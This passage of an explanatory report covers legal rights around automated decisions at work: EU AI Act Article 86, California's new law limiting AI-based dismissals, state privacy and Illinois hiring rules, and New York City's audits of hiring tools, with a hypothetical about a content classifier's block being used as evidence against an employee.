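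Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its start date is less clear. But it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems and may have little effect until those duties apply. The GDPR's right to an explanation already applies.

### Rules in the United States

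California has gone furthest on dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*), but signed a narrower version in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 July 2027, while National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January.

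Under the new law, an employer can't discipline or dismiss an employee by relying solely on an automated decision system. If it relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the result using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. For example, if software flags an employee as chronically absent and the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

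A response classifier might qualify as an automated decision system under the law, which covers any computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation, if someone uses it to assist or replace human judgement in a way that materially affects people. Suppose an employer has a model summarise staff messages, a classifier blocks one summary for violence, and the software reports the employee for threats. The classifier's category is now being used as evidence against her, but a reviewer couldn't corroborate it from the block alone and would have to read the messages.

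The law may be hard to enforce. It relies on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but legislators removed both provisions. Unlike the vetoed bill, the new law doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't help the 19 applicants.

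Other rules do cover hiring. From 1 January 2027, regulations from California's privacy agency will apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans and housing. People will have the right to receive advance notice and an explanation, and in some cases to opt out. Employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants about their use of AI in hiring since January 2026, and they break the state's civil rights law if they use a system that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group.

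New York City has required yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. They don't have to count blocked answers, so the employer in the example could pass every year while still rejecting people because of a filter.
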